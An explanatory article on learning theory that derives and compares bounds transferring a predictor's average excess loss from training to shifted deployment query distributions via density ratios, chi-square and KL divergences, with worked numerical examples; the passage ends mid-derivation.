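# Transferring average error bounds to shifted query distributions through density ratios

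## Average training error and a change in the questions asked

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model learns from and the inputs it receives in use. Developers usually judge a predictor (a rule that returns an answer, often a probability, for each input) by its average error on the kind of inputs it learned from, but users then send it a different mix. Lee and Ma (2025), in *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation*, mention credit models that learn from approved customers and then score rejected applicants, and medical images that vary with each hospital's equipment. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, add that people adapt to a model once they have it, which changes what they send. A predictor with a small average error can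 do badly after such a change if the inputs that become common are ones it already handled poorly. How badly it does depends on how much more often each input appears in use than in training.

Suppose a rain forecasting program serves two towns, one in a valley and one in the mountains. A *query* is an input the predictor must answer, here "Will it rain in this town tomorrow?" The *training distribution* P gives the probability of each query during training, and the *deployment distribution* Q gives its probability in use. In training, 90% of queries concern the valley and 10% the mountains. In deployment, a hiking club uses the program, and 80% of the club's queries concern the mountains. The true chance of rain, p, is 0.3 in the valley and 0.8 in the mountains. The program's answer, f, is 0.2 for the valley and 0.5 for the mountains.

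The *density ratio* w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the probability of query x in deployment divided by its probability in training. It is 0.2/0.9, about 0.22, for the valley and 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the mountains. (When queries vary continuously, w is a ratio of probability densities, hence the name.) Its average over P is 1 whenever every query with positive probability under Q also has positive probability under P, so if the ratio is above 1 on some queries, it must be below 1 on others. If the club also asks about an island that never came up in training, the ratio there is infinite. *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning (Feng and Tian, 2024) describes that case as not fixable in general.

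In the example, only the mix of queries changes, and the chance of rain in each town stays the same. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, where a "covariate" is an input variable.

### Excess loss

A loss scores an answer once the outcome is known, and lower scores are better. For an answer f, the squared loss is (1 − f)² if it rains and f² if it stays dry. The logarithmic loss is −ln f if it rains and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. The program answers 0.5 to the mountain query, so its expected squared loss is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.25. A forecaster who knew the true chance and answered 0.8 would still have an expected squared loss of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, because nobody can tell which days will be dry. The difference, 0.09, is due to the error in the program's answer.

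That difference is the *excess loss* e(x): the predictor's expected loss on query x minus the expected loss of the best possible answer to x. For squared loss on a yes/no question, the expected loss works out to (f − p)² + p(1 − p), so that

e(x) = (f − p)².

For logarithmic loss the same subtraction leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true probability to the answer,

e(x) = KL(p‖f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

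On the mountain query, the program's expected logarithmic loss is ln 2 = 0.693, and the lowest possible is 0.500. The formula gives the gap directly as 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 = 0.193.

| | P | Q | w | p | f | Squared excess | Logarithmic excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Mountains | 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.090 | 0.193 |
| Average over P | | | | | | 0.018 | 0.045 |
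| Average over Q | | | | | | 0.074 | 0.160 |

The average over P is the *training excess loss*, ε. Because this average covers the whole distribution, a finite test set can only estimate it.

Raw loss would hide most of the change here. The program's average raw squared loss rises by only about a tenth, from 0.223 over P to 0.244 over Q, while its excess loss quadruples. Mountain weather in this example is easier to predict than valley weather (0.8 is further from a coin toss than 0.3), so the unavoidable part of the loss falls from 0.205 to 0.170 as the program's own errors grow. Excess loss is also more practical for the bounds, which multiply a training average by some factor. A factor of 8 applied to 0.223 gives more than 1, the worst possible squared loss, so the resulting bound would rule nothing out. Raw loss can be measured on a test set, however, while excess loss depends on a p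 that nobody observes. When nothing better is available, raw loss can still serve as an upper limit on the excess, though often a poor one.

The split into an avoidable and an unavoidable part is informative because both losses are *strictly proper*. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, define a loss as proper if the true probability minimises the expected loss, and as strictly proper if nothing else does. Some natural scores are not strictly proper. Under absolute loss, the distance between the answer and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), the best answer on the mountain query is 1, which rewards a forecaster for exaggerating. A count of wrong calls, where the call is rain whenever f exceeds 0.5, gives 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

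For any strictly proper loss, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) recalls from older work, the expected loss is a generalised entropy, which is the unavoidable part, plus a Bregman divergence, which is the excess. A Bregman divergence is the vertical gap, at p, between a convex curve φ and the tangent to that curve at f:

φ(p) − φ(f) − (p − f)φ′(f).

With φ(p) = p² − p, the gap is (f − p)², and with φ(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), it is the KL divergence. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so excess loss is never negative. Much of the later argument depends on this.

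Many predictors train on logarithmic loss, while their users care how far the stated probability is from the true one. Pinsker's inequality connects the two. For a yes/no question, with natural logarithms, it reads

(f − p)² ≤ KL(p‖f)/2.

On the mountain query this inequality is 0.090 ≤ 0.096, so the two sides are close. Since it holds at each query, it also holds on average over any distribution. The training average of 0.045 in logarithmic excess therefore guarantees a mean squared probability error of at most 0.022, or a root mean squared error of at most about 0.15. Painsky and Wornell prove more generally that the KL divergence bounds, up to a constant, the excess under every smooth and convex loss in a large strictly proper family. For squared loss, the constant in their theorem is twice as large as Pinsker's.

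Pinsker's inequality is loose for rare events. If p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, the KL divergence is about 0.0067 and the inequality bounds the error by 0.058, more than six times its actual value. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a refined version, (f − p)² ≤ 2f · KL(p‖f) when f exceeds p, which lowers the bound to 0.012. Pinsker's inequality also excludes no possible error once the KL divergence reaches 2, because its bound is then at least 1. For that range, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) points to the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, |f − p| ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), which still gives a bound of 0.93 at a divergence of 2.

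A small squared excess does not imply a small logarithmic excess. For example, a program that answers 0 when the true chance is 0.01 has a squared excess of 0.0001 but an infinite logarithmic excess.

### Two conditions for carrying the error over

The bounds that transfer ε from P to Q all require that the right answer to each query be the same in training and deployment, and that e(x) be non-negative at every query.

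The average training error is informative about deployment only if the answer to each question stays the same. If the mountain climate dries out and p falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the program's errors there in deployment are measured against a different value of p than its errors in training. For squared loss, Lee and Ma require slightly less than the classical definition of covariate shift. The mean outcome at each input must stay the same, but the spread around it may change. For a yes/no question, the mean is the probability of a yes, so their condition is no weaker than the classical one.

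The assumption can also fail, less obviously, when queries omit relevant information. Suppose the training queries all came in summer and the hiking club asks in winter. "Rain in the valley tomorrow" then has a different chance of being true in the two periods, even though the climate is stable. Adding the month to the query restores the assumption, since the chance of rain in the valley in January is the same whoever asks. But training contained no January queries, so the problem now appears as an infinite density ratio w, where it is at least visible. Credit models have the same problem if loan officers approved people partly on impressions that the application form does not record.

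In some designs, the right answer to a query does not depend on how often it is asked. For example, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a predictor toward a Bayesian posterior, so the right answer to every query is the probability that follows from a chosen prior and a given dataset.

Excess loss is never negative when a predictor is compared with the best possible answer to each query. Learning theory often compares a predictor f, chosen from a limited class of models, with the class member that has the lowest average loss. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) defines the usual excess risk this way, as f's average loss minus the lowest average loss in the class. That class member can do worse than f on some queries, and f's excess loss on those queries is then negative.

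The two towns show why a bound on excess error relative to the best class member may not transfer. Suppose the class contains only forecasters that quote a single number for the whole region. Under the training mix P, the best such number is 0.35, the average chance of rain, and its squared errors are 0.0025 in the valley and 0.2025 in the mountains. A forecaster that quotes 0.3 is exactly right in the valley and off by 0.5 in the mountains, so its squared errors are 0 and 0.25. Its excess over the best class member is therefore −0.0025 in the valley and +0.0475 in the mountains. Over P the excess averages 0.0025, because valley queries are frequent enough for their small negative excess to cancel much of the positive excess from the mountains. Over the deployment mix Q it averages 0.0375, fifteen times as much, although no query has become more than eight times as frequent. For a forecaster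 that quotes 0.34, the average excess rises from 0.0001 in training to 0.0071 in deployment, a factor of 71. The factor grows without limit as the quoted number approaches 0.35 from below, so no fixed multiple of the training excess can bound the deployment excess. If error is measured against the true probabilities instead, the average squared error of the forecaster that quotes 0.3 rises from 0.025 to 0.2, a factor of exactly 8.

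The best class member also depends on the mix. Over Q it is 0.7, and the number that was optimal in training now has an excess of 0.1225. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) treats this as the serious case of covariate shift, for which Shimodaira (2000) proposed weighting training examples by w(x). The problem disappears if the class contains the true model. Feng and Tian show for logarithmic loss that the excess of any other model over the true one is a KL divergence at each input, so the true model has the lowest loss at every query and therefore under every mix. Hanneke and Kpotufe accordingly assume, for their own density-ratio bound, both fixed conditional outcomes and a class that contains a predictor with the lowest expected loss at almost every input.

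Real model classes rarely contain the true answer. The remedy is to measure error against it anyway, as Amortila and colleagues do, and to accept that ε then includes whatever error the class forces on its members, which more data will not remove. Their main negative example has a class of just two predictors. One is slightly off everywhere, say by at most 0.1, so its squared error is at most 0.01 under any query distribution. The other is perfect on most inputs and badly wrong on a small region, with the sizes set so that it does very slightly better in training. Least squares with unlimited data therefore selects the second. If deployment queries concentrate on the bad region, making it 25 times as frequent as in training, the squared error there comes arbitrarily close to 0.25. The density ratio still bounds the deployment error, because the errors in this example are non-negative, but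 the bound is large.

Under both conditions, a developer has ε, the sum of P(x)e(x) over all queries, but wants the sum of Q(x)e(x), which is also the P-average of w(x)e(x). The developer generally can't determine the individual values e(x), and very different values can give the same ε. In the example of the two towns, if a squared excess of 0.018 over P comes entirely from the valley, with e = 0.02 there and 0 in the mountains, it falls to 0.004 in deployment. If it comes entirely from the mountains, with e = 0.18 there and 0 in the valley, it rises to 0.144. Hanneke and Kpotufe call the largest deployment excess possible for a given training excess the *weak modulus of transfer*. If the class allows any pair of answers for the two towns, the modulus at 0.018 is 0.144.

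## The bound by the largest density ratio

Rearranging the definition w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) gives Q(x) = P(x)w(x) for every query that can occur in training. Write E_P and E_Q for averages over P and Q. Substituting for Q(x) in the deployment average gives the change-of-distribution identity:

E_Q[e] = Σ Q(x)e(x) = Σ P(x)w(x)e(x) = E_P[w·e].

For the rain program, the sum on the right is 0.9 × 0.22 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 8 × 0.090 = 0.074, which agrees with the direct calculation. The identity fails if deployment includes a query that training never produces, because the sum over P has no term for it. When queries vary continuously, integrals replace the sums, and w is the Radon–Nikodym derivative of Q with respect to P, as the blog post *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) points out.

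The individual errors are usually unknown, but no ratio exceeds the largest one, W, and no excess loss is negative, so replacing every w(x) by W can't lower any term of the sum:

E_Q[e] = E_P[w·e] ≤ W·E_P[e] = W·ε.

For the rain program, W is 8 and the bound is 8 × 0.018 = 0.144, about twice the true value of 0.074. No such bound held for the forecasters measured against the best class member, because some of their excess losses were negative.

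Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, call this the standard distribution shift bound. They define W as the smallest number such that no set of queries is more than W times as probable in deployment as in training. In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a fixed record of past decisions, researchers call the same quantity a concentrability coefficient.

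The bound also appears in recent work on language models. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, study models that classify a query with the help of labelled examples fetched from a database. They allow the database to differ from the queries both in its mix of inputs and in its labels. Their bound on the deployment excess is

(share of queries with unreliable labels) + (λ/κ) × (excess on the database distribution).

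λ caps the density ratio, and κ measures how decisively the database favours the right label relative to the deployment distribution. If the right answers are the same in both, the unreliable share is 0 and κ is 1, so the factor is just λ. If the database labels are only half as decisive, κ is 0.5 and the factor doubles. The unreliable share is added to the bound to account for changed answers, and more data from the same database can't remove it. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the database can guarantee an error below half that share in every case their assumptions allow.

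### When the bound is exact

Without an upper limit on the excess loss, nothing smaller than W·ε can be guaranteed from ε and the density ratios. Suppose the ratio is largest on a query x*, and the predictor is perfect everywhere else. All of the training error then comes from x*, so e(x*) = ε/P(x*), and the deployment average is

Q(x*) × ε/P(x*) = W·ε.

If the ratio approaches W without reaching it, concentrating the errors where the ratio is nearly W can bring the deployment average arbitrarily close to W·ε. If the ratio is unbounded, concentrating the errors where it is large can make the deployment average arbitrarily large, so ε alone does not bound it.

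Many losses do have a limit, however. Squared excess on a yes/no question never exceeds 1. Logarithmic excess has no limit in general, but a predictor whose answers always stay between 0.01 and 0.99 has an excess of at most ln 100, about 4.6. Such a limit is called the *loss cap* B. With a cap, the construction can put all the error on the queries with the largest ratio only if their total probability under P is at least ε/B. The rain example meets this condition because mountain queries make up a tenth of training and ε is only 0.018, so the largest possible deployment excess found earlier, 0.144, equals W·ε.

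### Deployment on part of the training population

Suppose deployment draws only from a subset S of the training queries and keeps their relative frequencies. A company might release a program in one region after training it on data from the whole country. Then Q(x) = P(x)/P(S) inside S and 0 outside it. Every query in S has the ratio 1/P(S), so W = 1/P(S) and the bound becomes

E_Q[e] ≤ ε/P(S).

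If the region supplied 2% of the training queries, its average error can be up to 50 times the national average. It reaches that value when the predictor makes no errors elsewhere. If the loss is capped at B, the worst case is the smaller of ε/P(S) and B, so the bound ε/P(S) is exact until it reaches the cap. A bound at or above the cap is *vacuous*, meaning it excludes nothing. If S contains a single query x, the error on that query is at most ε/P(x).

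A deployment population need not be a clean subset to fit this description. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, call Q a subpopulation of P with share a if

P = aQ + (1 − a)Q′

for some other distribution Q′. Since Q′ can't assign negative probabilities, a·Q(x) can be at most P(x) for every query, which means that w(x) is at most 1/a. Conversely, if the largest ratio is W, then Q can make up a share 1/W of P, and some valid Q′ accounts for the rest.

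The hiking club, for instance, has W = 8. The training mix of 90% valley and 10% mountain queries would arise if club members sent one query in eight and all other users asked only about the valley. The club's valley queries would make up 0.2/8 = 0.025 of the total and the other users' queries 0.875, which add up to 0.9. A group that sends an eighth of all queries can't have an average error of more than eight times the overall average, because the other users' errors can't be negative and so can't offset the group's.

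### The worst case for a known deployment mix

The simple bound uses only one number about the deployment distribution Q. If the developer knows Q in full and the loss is capped, they can compute a sharper bound by finding the errors e(x), each between 0 and B, that average ε over P and have the largest possible average over Q.

A small amount of training error, moved from a query with ratio 2 to a query with ratio 5, leaves ε unchanged and raises the deployment average by 3 times that amount. In the worst case, therefore, no error sits on a query while a query with a higher ratio still has room for more. This gives a procedure:

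1. Sort the queries from the highest ratio to the lowest.
2. Starting at the top, set e(x) = B. Each query uses up P(x)B of the training error.
3. Stop when the training error used equals ε. The last query may receive only part of B.

The queries with maximal error then have a total probability of ε/B under P, with the last query counted in proportion to its error. The worst average error in deployment is B times the probability of the same set under Q.

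Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, prove a general version of this result for yes/no classifiers scored by hinge loss, a convex substitute for counting mistakes. Their training data mix examples from the deployment distribution with examples from another source. Each location has its own multiplier from training error to deployment error, which is the density ratio when the label probabilities do not change. Each location also has its own cap, since a wrong classification is only slightly worse than the right one where the two labels are almost equally likely. The procedure above can allow for this by using a separate B(x) for each query. They show that at every level of training error some predictor attains the worst case, so no better guarantee can follow from the average alone. When the label probabilities do change, the worst-case deployment error can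 be above zero even for predictors that are perfect on the training mixture.

Consider a predictor with ε = 0.001 and B = 1 that faces three classes of query:

| Query class | P | Q | Ratio w | Most training error the class can hold | Worst-case training error | Resulting deployment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Occasional | 0.0999 | 0.49 | 4.9 | 0.0999 | 0.0009 | 0.0044 |
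| Rare | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 1 | 0.001 | 0.0144 |

The largest ratio is 100, so the simple bound is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. The exact worst case is about 0.0144, roughly a seventh of the bound. The rare class has the highest ratio, but even if the predictor is completely wrong on it, it accounts for only 0.0001 of the training error. In the worst case, the remaining 0.0009 comes from the occasional class, where each unit of training error adds only 4.9 units of deployment error.

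The simple bound multiplies the entire training error by 100, as if all of it came from rare queries. Their average excess loss would then have to be 0.001/0.0001 = 10, ten times the cap. Rare queries make up 1% of deployment, so because their loss is capped, they can add at most 0.01 to the average excess loss there.

The size of the gap depends on ε:

| ε | Simple bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
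| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0144 |
| 0.01 | 1 (vacuous) | 0.0586 |
| 0.1 | 10 (vacuous) | 0.50 |

Up to ε = 0.0001, all the error can fall on the rare class, and the two columns agree. Between ε = 0.0001 and ε = 0.1, the worst case grows by 4.9 for each unit of training error, and above 0.1 it grows by only 0.56. A developer who reads only the simple bound would also misjudge the value of further training. Reducing ε from 0.001 to 0.0001 improves the simple bound tenfold but lowers the exact worst case by less than a third, because the predictor may still be wrong on every rare query. The average error starts to limit the error on that class only when ε falls below 0.0001.

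Grouping queries into classes doesn't change the worst case as long as the ratio is constant within each class, because then only the total error in each class affects the deployment average. If some occasional queries had a ratio of 20 and others a ratio of 2, errors on those with a ratio of 20 would raise the worst case above 0.0144.

### A bound with an adjustable factor

A developer can get most of this improvement without sorting every query. Choose any number c ≥ 0 and split the ratio into c and the remainder, w − c. Where the remainder is positive, e(x) is at most B, and where it is negative, dropping it only raises the total. Hence

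E_Q[e] ≤ c·ε + B·E_P[(w − c)₊],

where (w − c)₊ means w − c if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The bound multiplies all the training error by c and then adds an allowance for queries whose ratio exceeds c, as though the predictor were completely wrong on them. With c = W the allowance disappears and the result is W·ε. With c = 0 the result is the loss cap, B.

In the three-class example, c = 10 gives 0.01 + 0.0001 × 90 = 0.019, close to the exact value. Setting c to 4.9, the ratio of the occasional class, gives 0.0049 + 0.0095 = 0.0144, which is the exact value. The best c is always the ratio of the last class that the sorting procedure reaches. Chen and Feng prove the corresponding statement for their setting, where the exact worst-case curve is the lower envelope of the lines for different values of c.

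This form still gives a useful bound in many cases where W is infinite. Suppose queries differ in one measurement, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean moves from 0 in training to 0.05 in deployment. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* uses this example to argue that assuming a finite W is "so incredibly restrictive as to be useless". The ratio at x is exp(0.05x − 0.00125), which grows without limit but exceeds 100 only beyond x = 92. The simple bound is therefore infinite even though the two distributions are almost identical.

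With ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the sorting procedure puts all the error on the top 0.1% of training queries, those above x = 3.09. The same region has a probability of about 0.00118 in deployment, so the exact worst case is only 18% above the training error. Queries with enormous ratios have almost no effect because they almost never occur in either distribution. Bounds based on averages of the ratio, such as the chi-square divergence, are also finite here.

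### The link to hypothesis testing

The sorting procedure solves an old problem in statistics, how best to test whether a single query came from training or from deployment. The test's false-alarm rate is the probability that it attributes a training query to deployment, and its power is the probability that it correctly identifies a deployment query. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for a fixed false-alarm rate, the most powerful test attributes a query to deployment when its density ratio exceeds a threshold. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) restates their lemma to prove guarantees for image classifiers.

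The worst-case predictor is wrong on exactly the queries that such a test flags. The worst deployment average is B times the power of the best test with a false-alarm rate of ε/B. In the three-class example, a test that flags 0.1% of training queries can flag at most 1.44% of deployment queries. If it is hard to tell from a single query which distribution it came from, as with the two normal distributions, a small training error implies a small deployment error.

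*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) uses the same calculation to protect classifiers from small malicious changes to their inputs. Its classifier adds random noise to an input many times and reports how often each answer comes up. Given the right answer's frequency for the original input, Lee and colleagues calculate the lowest frequency it could have for an altered one. The distributions of noisy copies of the two inputs correspond to P and Q. They divide the possible copies into regions of constant ratio, sort the regions, and assign the right answer to them in order until it reaches the observed frequency, filling the last region only in part. This minimises the right answer's frequency for the altered input, and so maximises the error.

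### The worst case for a known largest ratio

Often the developer can't specify Q but can justify a limit on W, for example by arguing that no future group of users will ask anything more than 20 times as often as the training population did. If the errors e(x) are known or well estimated, the remaining task is to find the deployment distribution with the largest average error within that limit.

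Each query can receive a deployment probability of at most W·P(x). The worst distribution gives this maximum to the queries with the largest errors and continues down the list until the probabilities add up to 1. By then it has covered a share 1/W of the training distribution. The worst deployment average is therefore the mean of e(x) over the worst 1/W share of training queries, a quantity known in finance as the *conditional value at risk*. For W = 20 it is the average error on the worst 5%. Li and colleagues give an equivalent formula that avoids a search over distributions:

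min over η of { η + W·E_P[(e − η)₊] }.

The minimum occurs when η is the error that separates the worst 1/W share of queries from the rest. Apart from ties at that error, the worst deployment distribution is again the subset case, where S is that worst share and P(S) = 1/W.

For a finite list of query classes, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) states the same limit as q ≤ p/(1 − α), so that W = 1/(1 − α), and a class at the edge of the worst share counts only in part. Suppose measurements on the three classes give an excess loss of 0.0005 on common queries, 0.005 on occasional ones and 0.505 on rare ones. These average to ε = 0.001. For W = 100, the worst 1% of training consists of all the rare queries, with a share of 0.0001, and occasional queries with a share of 0.0099. The mean error over that 1% is

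(0.0001 × 0.505 + 0.0099 × 0.005)/0.01 = 0.010.

No deployment mix with a largest ratio of 100 or less can give this predictor an average error above the conditional value at risk. The mix Q in the example gives 0.0078. The simple bound is ten times the conditional value at risk because it allows for any pattern of errors with the same average.

If the developer knows neither Q nor the individual errors, the simple bound can't generally be improved. A predictor might be completely wrong on 0.1% of training queries and perfect on the rest, so that ε is again 0.001. If deployment draws from only 1% of the training queries, including all those the predictor gets wrong, the largest ratio is 100 and the average deployment error is 0.1, exactly W·ε. The lower figure of 0.0144 depends on knowing that only 1% of deployment queries will have a ratio of 100.

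Li and colleagues use conditional value at risk to check models before release. They apply it to raw loss, averaged over people who share chosen attributes such as age and race. In one example, a model predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, they find the smallest of these groups, which makes up 5% of the data, and compute the worst average error over all subpopulations at least that large. This corresponds to W = 20. The worst-case error also covers groups that nobody defined in advance, which is useful because the model's errors vary more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

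A developer can also start from the highest acceptable average loss and find the smallest subpopulation share at which the worst-case average loss stays within it. If that share is 10%, the average loss stays acceptable under any change in the mix of attributes whose largest density ratio is at most 10. This guarantee covers only changes in the mix of the chosen attributes. If patients within each combination of age and race become sicker, and the model does worse on sicker patients, the average loss for each combination rises and the guarantee no longer holds.

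## Bounds by the chi-square divergence and other averages of the ratio

Queries that almost nobody asks can make the largest ratio W enormous, but an average of the density ratio counts each query only as often as it occurs. The most common choice is the *chi-square divergence* χ², the variance of w under P. Because w averages 1 over P,

1 + χ² = E_P[w²] = Σ Q(x)²/P(x) = E_Q[w].

In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri prove this identity in terms of the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions. The last expression is the average ratio among the queries that users actually send. In the three-class example it is 0.28 + 2.40 + 1.00 = 3.68. The rare queries contribute only 1.00 of this, although their ratio is 100. An average can't exceed the maximum, so 1 + χ² is never more than W.

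### Why the training loss enters under a square root

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. For w and e this gives

E_Q[e] = E_P[w·e] ≤ √(E_P[w²]) · √(E_P[e²]) = √((1 + χ²)·E_P[e²]).

The factor √(1 + χ²) therefore multiplies the root mean square of the excess loss, which is larger than the mean whenever the errors are uneven. A developer who has measured the errors can use this form directly. For the predictor with an excess loss of 0.0005 on common queries, 0.005 on occasional ones and 0.505 on rare ones, E_P[e²] is 0.000028 and the bound is 0.0102, compared with a true deployment average of 0.0078.

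A developer who knows only ε has to limit E_P[e²] in some other way. With a loss cap, e² is at most B·e at every query, so

E_Q[e] ≤ √((1 + χ²)·B·ε).

For ε = 0.001 and B = 1, the bound is 0.061, which is lower than the 0.1 from the largest ratio but about four times the exact worst case of 0.0144. Without a cap on the error, a few enormous errors can make E_P[e²] infinite while ε stays small, and the inequality then gives no finite bound.

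The phrase "training loss times a chi-square factor" describes this bound only loosely, because that product can be smaller than the deployment average. In the example the product is 3.68 × 0.001 = 0.0037, but some predictors with the same ε have a deployment average of 0.0144. Because of the square root, ε must fall a hundredfold for the bound to fall tenfold. The simple bound W·ε is proportional to ε, so it becomes the lower of the two once ε is below (1 + χ²)B/W², which is 0.00037 here.

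No proof can remove the square root from the bound. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) construct a bad deployment distribution for any yes/no classifier that is wrong on a share ε of training queries. They make every wrong query √(χ²/ε) times as frequent and reduce the frequency of the others to compensate. The new distribution has a chi-square divergence of at most χ² and an error rate of √(χ²·ε). With χ² = 2.68 and ε = 0.001, the wrong queries become 52 times as frequent and the error rate rises to 0.052. The multiplier grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed multiple of ε bounds the error rate for all distributions with a given χ².

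The square root costs less if the excess loss is a squared probability error and the developer wants to bound the ordinary distance |f − p|. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

E_Q[|f − p|] ≤ √((1 + χ²)·ε),

with no loss cap. For the rain program, 1 + χ² is 6.44 and ε is 0.018, so the average error in the stated probability is at most 0.34 for the hiking club. Its true value is 0.26.

### Bounding the change in loss

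If deployment is identical to training, χ² is 0 and the deployment average is just ε, yet the capped bound still gives √(B·ε). For ε = 0.001 that is 0.032, more than thirty times too high. The remedy is to bound only the change in the average. Since w − 1 averages 0 over P, subtracting the constant ε from e makes no difference to their product's average:

E_Q[e] − ε = E_P[(w − 1)(e − ε)] ≤ √(χ²·Var_P(e)).

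This centred bound shrinks to ε as the shift disappears and is never larger than the uncentred one. If only ε and the cap are known, the variance can be bounded by ε(B − ε), and the bound in the three-class example is then 0.001 + 0.052 = 0.053.

The improvement is much greater for small shifts. For the normal distribution whose mean moves from 0 to 0.05, χ² is exp(0.05²) − 1, or 0.0025. With ε = 0.001, the uncentred bound is 0.032, the centred bound is 0.0026, and the exact worst case is 0.00118.

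If two predictors have the same ε, the one whose errors are spread more evenly across queries has a smaller variance term and therefore a better guarantee under distribution shift. If a predictor has the same excess loss on every query, the variance is zero and its average excess loss is the same under any query distribution.

### Other powers of the ratio

Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case of Hölder's inequality, which allows a power other than 2. For any α > 1,

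E_P[w·e] ≤ (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[e^(α/(α−1))])^(1−1/α).

With a loss cap, e^(α/(α−1)) is at most B^(1/(α−1))·e, which leaves

E_Q[e] ≤ (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) · B^(1/α) · ε^(1−1/α).

Mansour and colleagues prove this form, which at α = 2 is the chi-square bound. As α grows, the exponent of ε improves toward 1 but the first factor increases toward W, so the bound approaches W·ε. In the three-class example, the bound is smallest near α = 2.7, where it is 0.047.

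Powers of the ratio below 2 are useful when large ratios are too common for χ² to be finite. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in training and 1.5 in deployment. Cortes and colleagues show that χ² is finite only if the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 of the deployment one. Here the fraction is 0.67, so χ² is infinite. But for α = 1.5, E_P[w^α] is 4/3, and with ε = 0.001 and B = 1 the bound is 0.12. The largest deployment error actually possible is 0.028, which occurs when all the error is at the extremes of the training distribution.

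Mansour and colleagues' version is for developers who have several training distributions and a separate predictor for each. They average the predictors' answers to each query, giving more weight to predictors whose training distributions include that query more often. The bound then depends on the distance from Q to the nearest mixture of the training distributions. If Q is such a mixture and each predictor has an average loss of at most ε on its training distribution, a suitable combination also has an average loss of at most ε on Q. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that each query has the same correct answer in all the distributions.

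### Setting the largest ratios aside

All of these averages are infinite if deployment includes even one query that training never produces. A truncated bound treats such queries separately. Like the bound with an adjustable factor, it multiplies the training error by a threshold M and treats the predictor as completely wrong on queries whose ratio exceeds M:

E_Q[e] ≤ M·ε + B·Q(w > M).

This requires only the probability that a deployment query has a ratio above M, regardless of how far above. If 1% of the hiking club's queries concerned the island, they would add at most 0.01·B. In the three-class example, M = 4.905 covers the common and occasional queries and gives a bound of 0.0049 + 0.0100 = 0.0149. The bound with an adjustable factor c gives 0.0144 at nearly the same threshold because it doesn't count the training error on rare queries twice. Simchowitz and colleagues use a bound of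 the same form, a multiple of the training loss plus a constant, to extend their results to infinite ratios.

The truncated bound also leads back to the chi-square bound. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds M with a probability of at most its average divided by M. The average of w under Q is 1 + χ², so

E_Q[e] ≤ M·ε + B(1 + χ²)/M.

The best M makes the two terms equal, and their sum is then 2√((1 + χ²)·B·ε), twice the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. A developer who knows the average ratio but not its distribution can therefore use truncation to get a bound close to the chi-square bound.

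### The Kullback–Leibler bound

The KL divergence from deployment to training is the Q-average of the logarithm of the ratio, KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ln w]. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of very large ratios. Since the logarithm is concave, E_Q[ln w] is at most ln E_Q[w] = ln(1 + χ²). This gives KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ², a relation that *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) lists. In the three-class example, the KL divergence is 0.53 and ln(1 + χ²) is 1.30.

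The Donsker–Varadhan inequality turns this divergence into a bound. For any function g of the query,

E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[exp(g)].

The inequality follows because E_P[exp(g)] is at least E_Q[exp(g)/w] and, by the concavity of the logarithm, ln E_Q[exp(g)/w] is at least E_Q[g − ln w] = E_Q[g] − KL(Q‖P). Wang and Mao (2024), in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, derive the same inequality from a general formula for f-divergences, which include both KL and chi-square.

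To apply it, let g be the excess loss multiplied by ln(B/ε)/B. Then exp(g) is 1 where the predictor is perfect and B/ε where it is completely wrong. The exponential is convex, so between these points it lies below the straight line that joins them:

exp(g) ≤ 1 + (e/B)(B/ε − 1).

The P-average of the right-hand side is 2 − ε/B, which is less than 2. Hence

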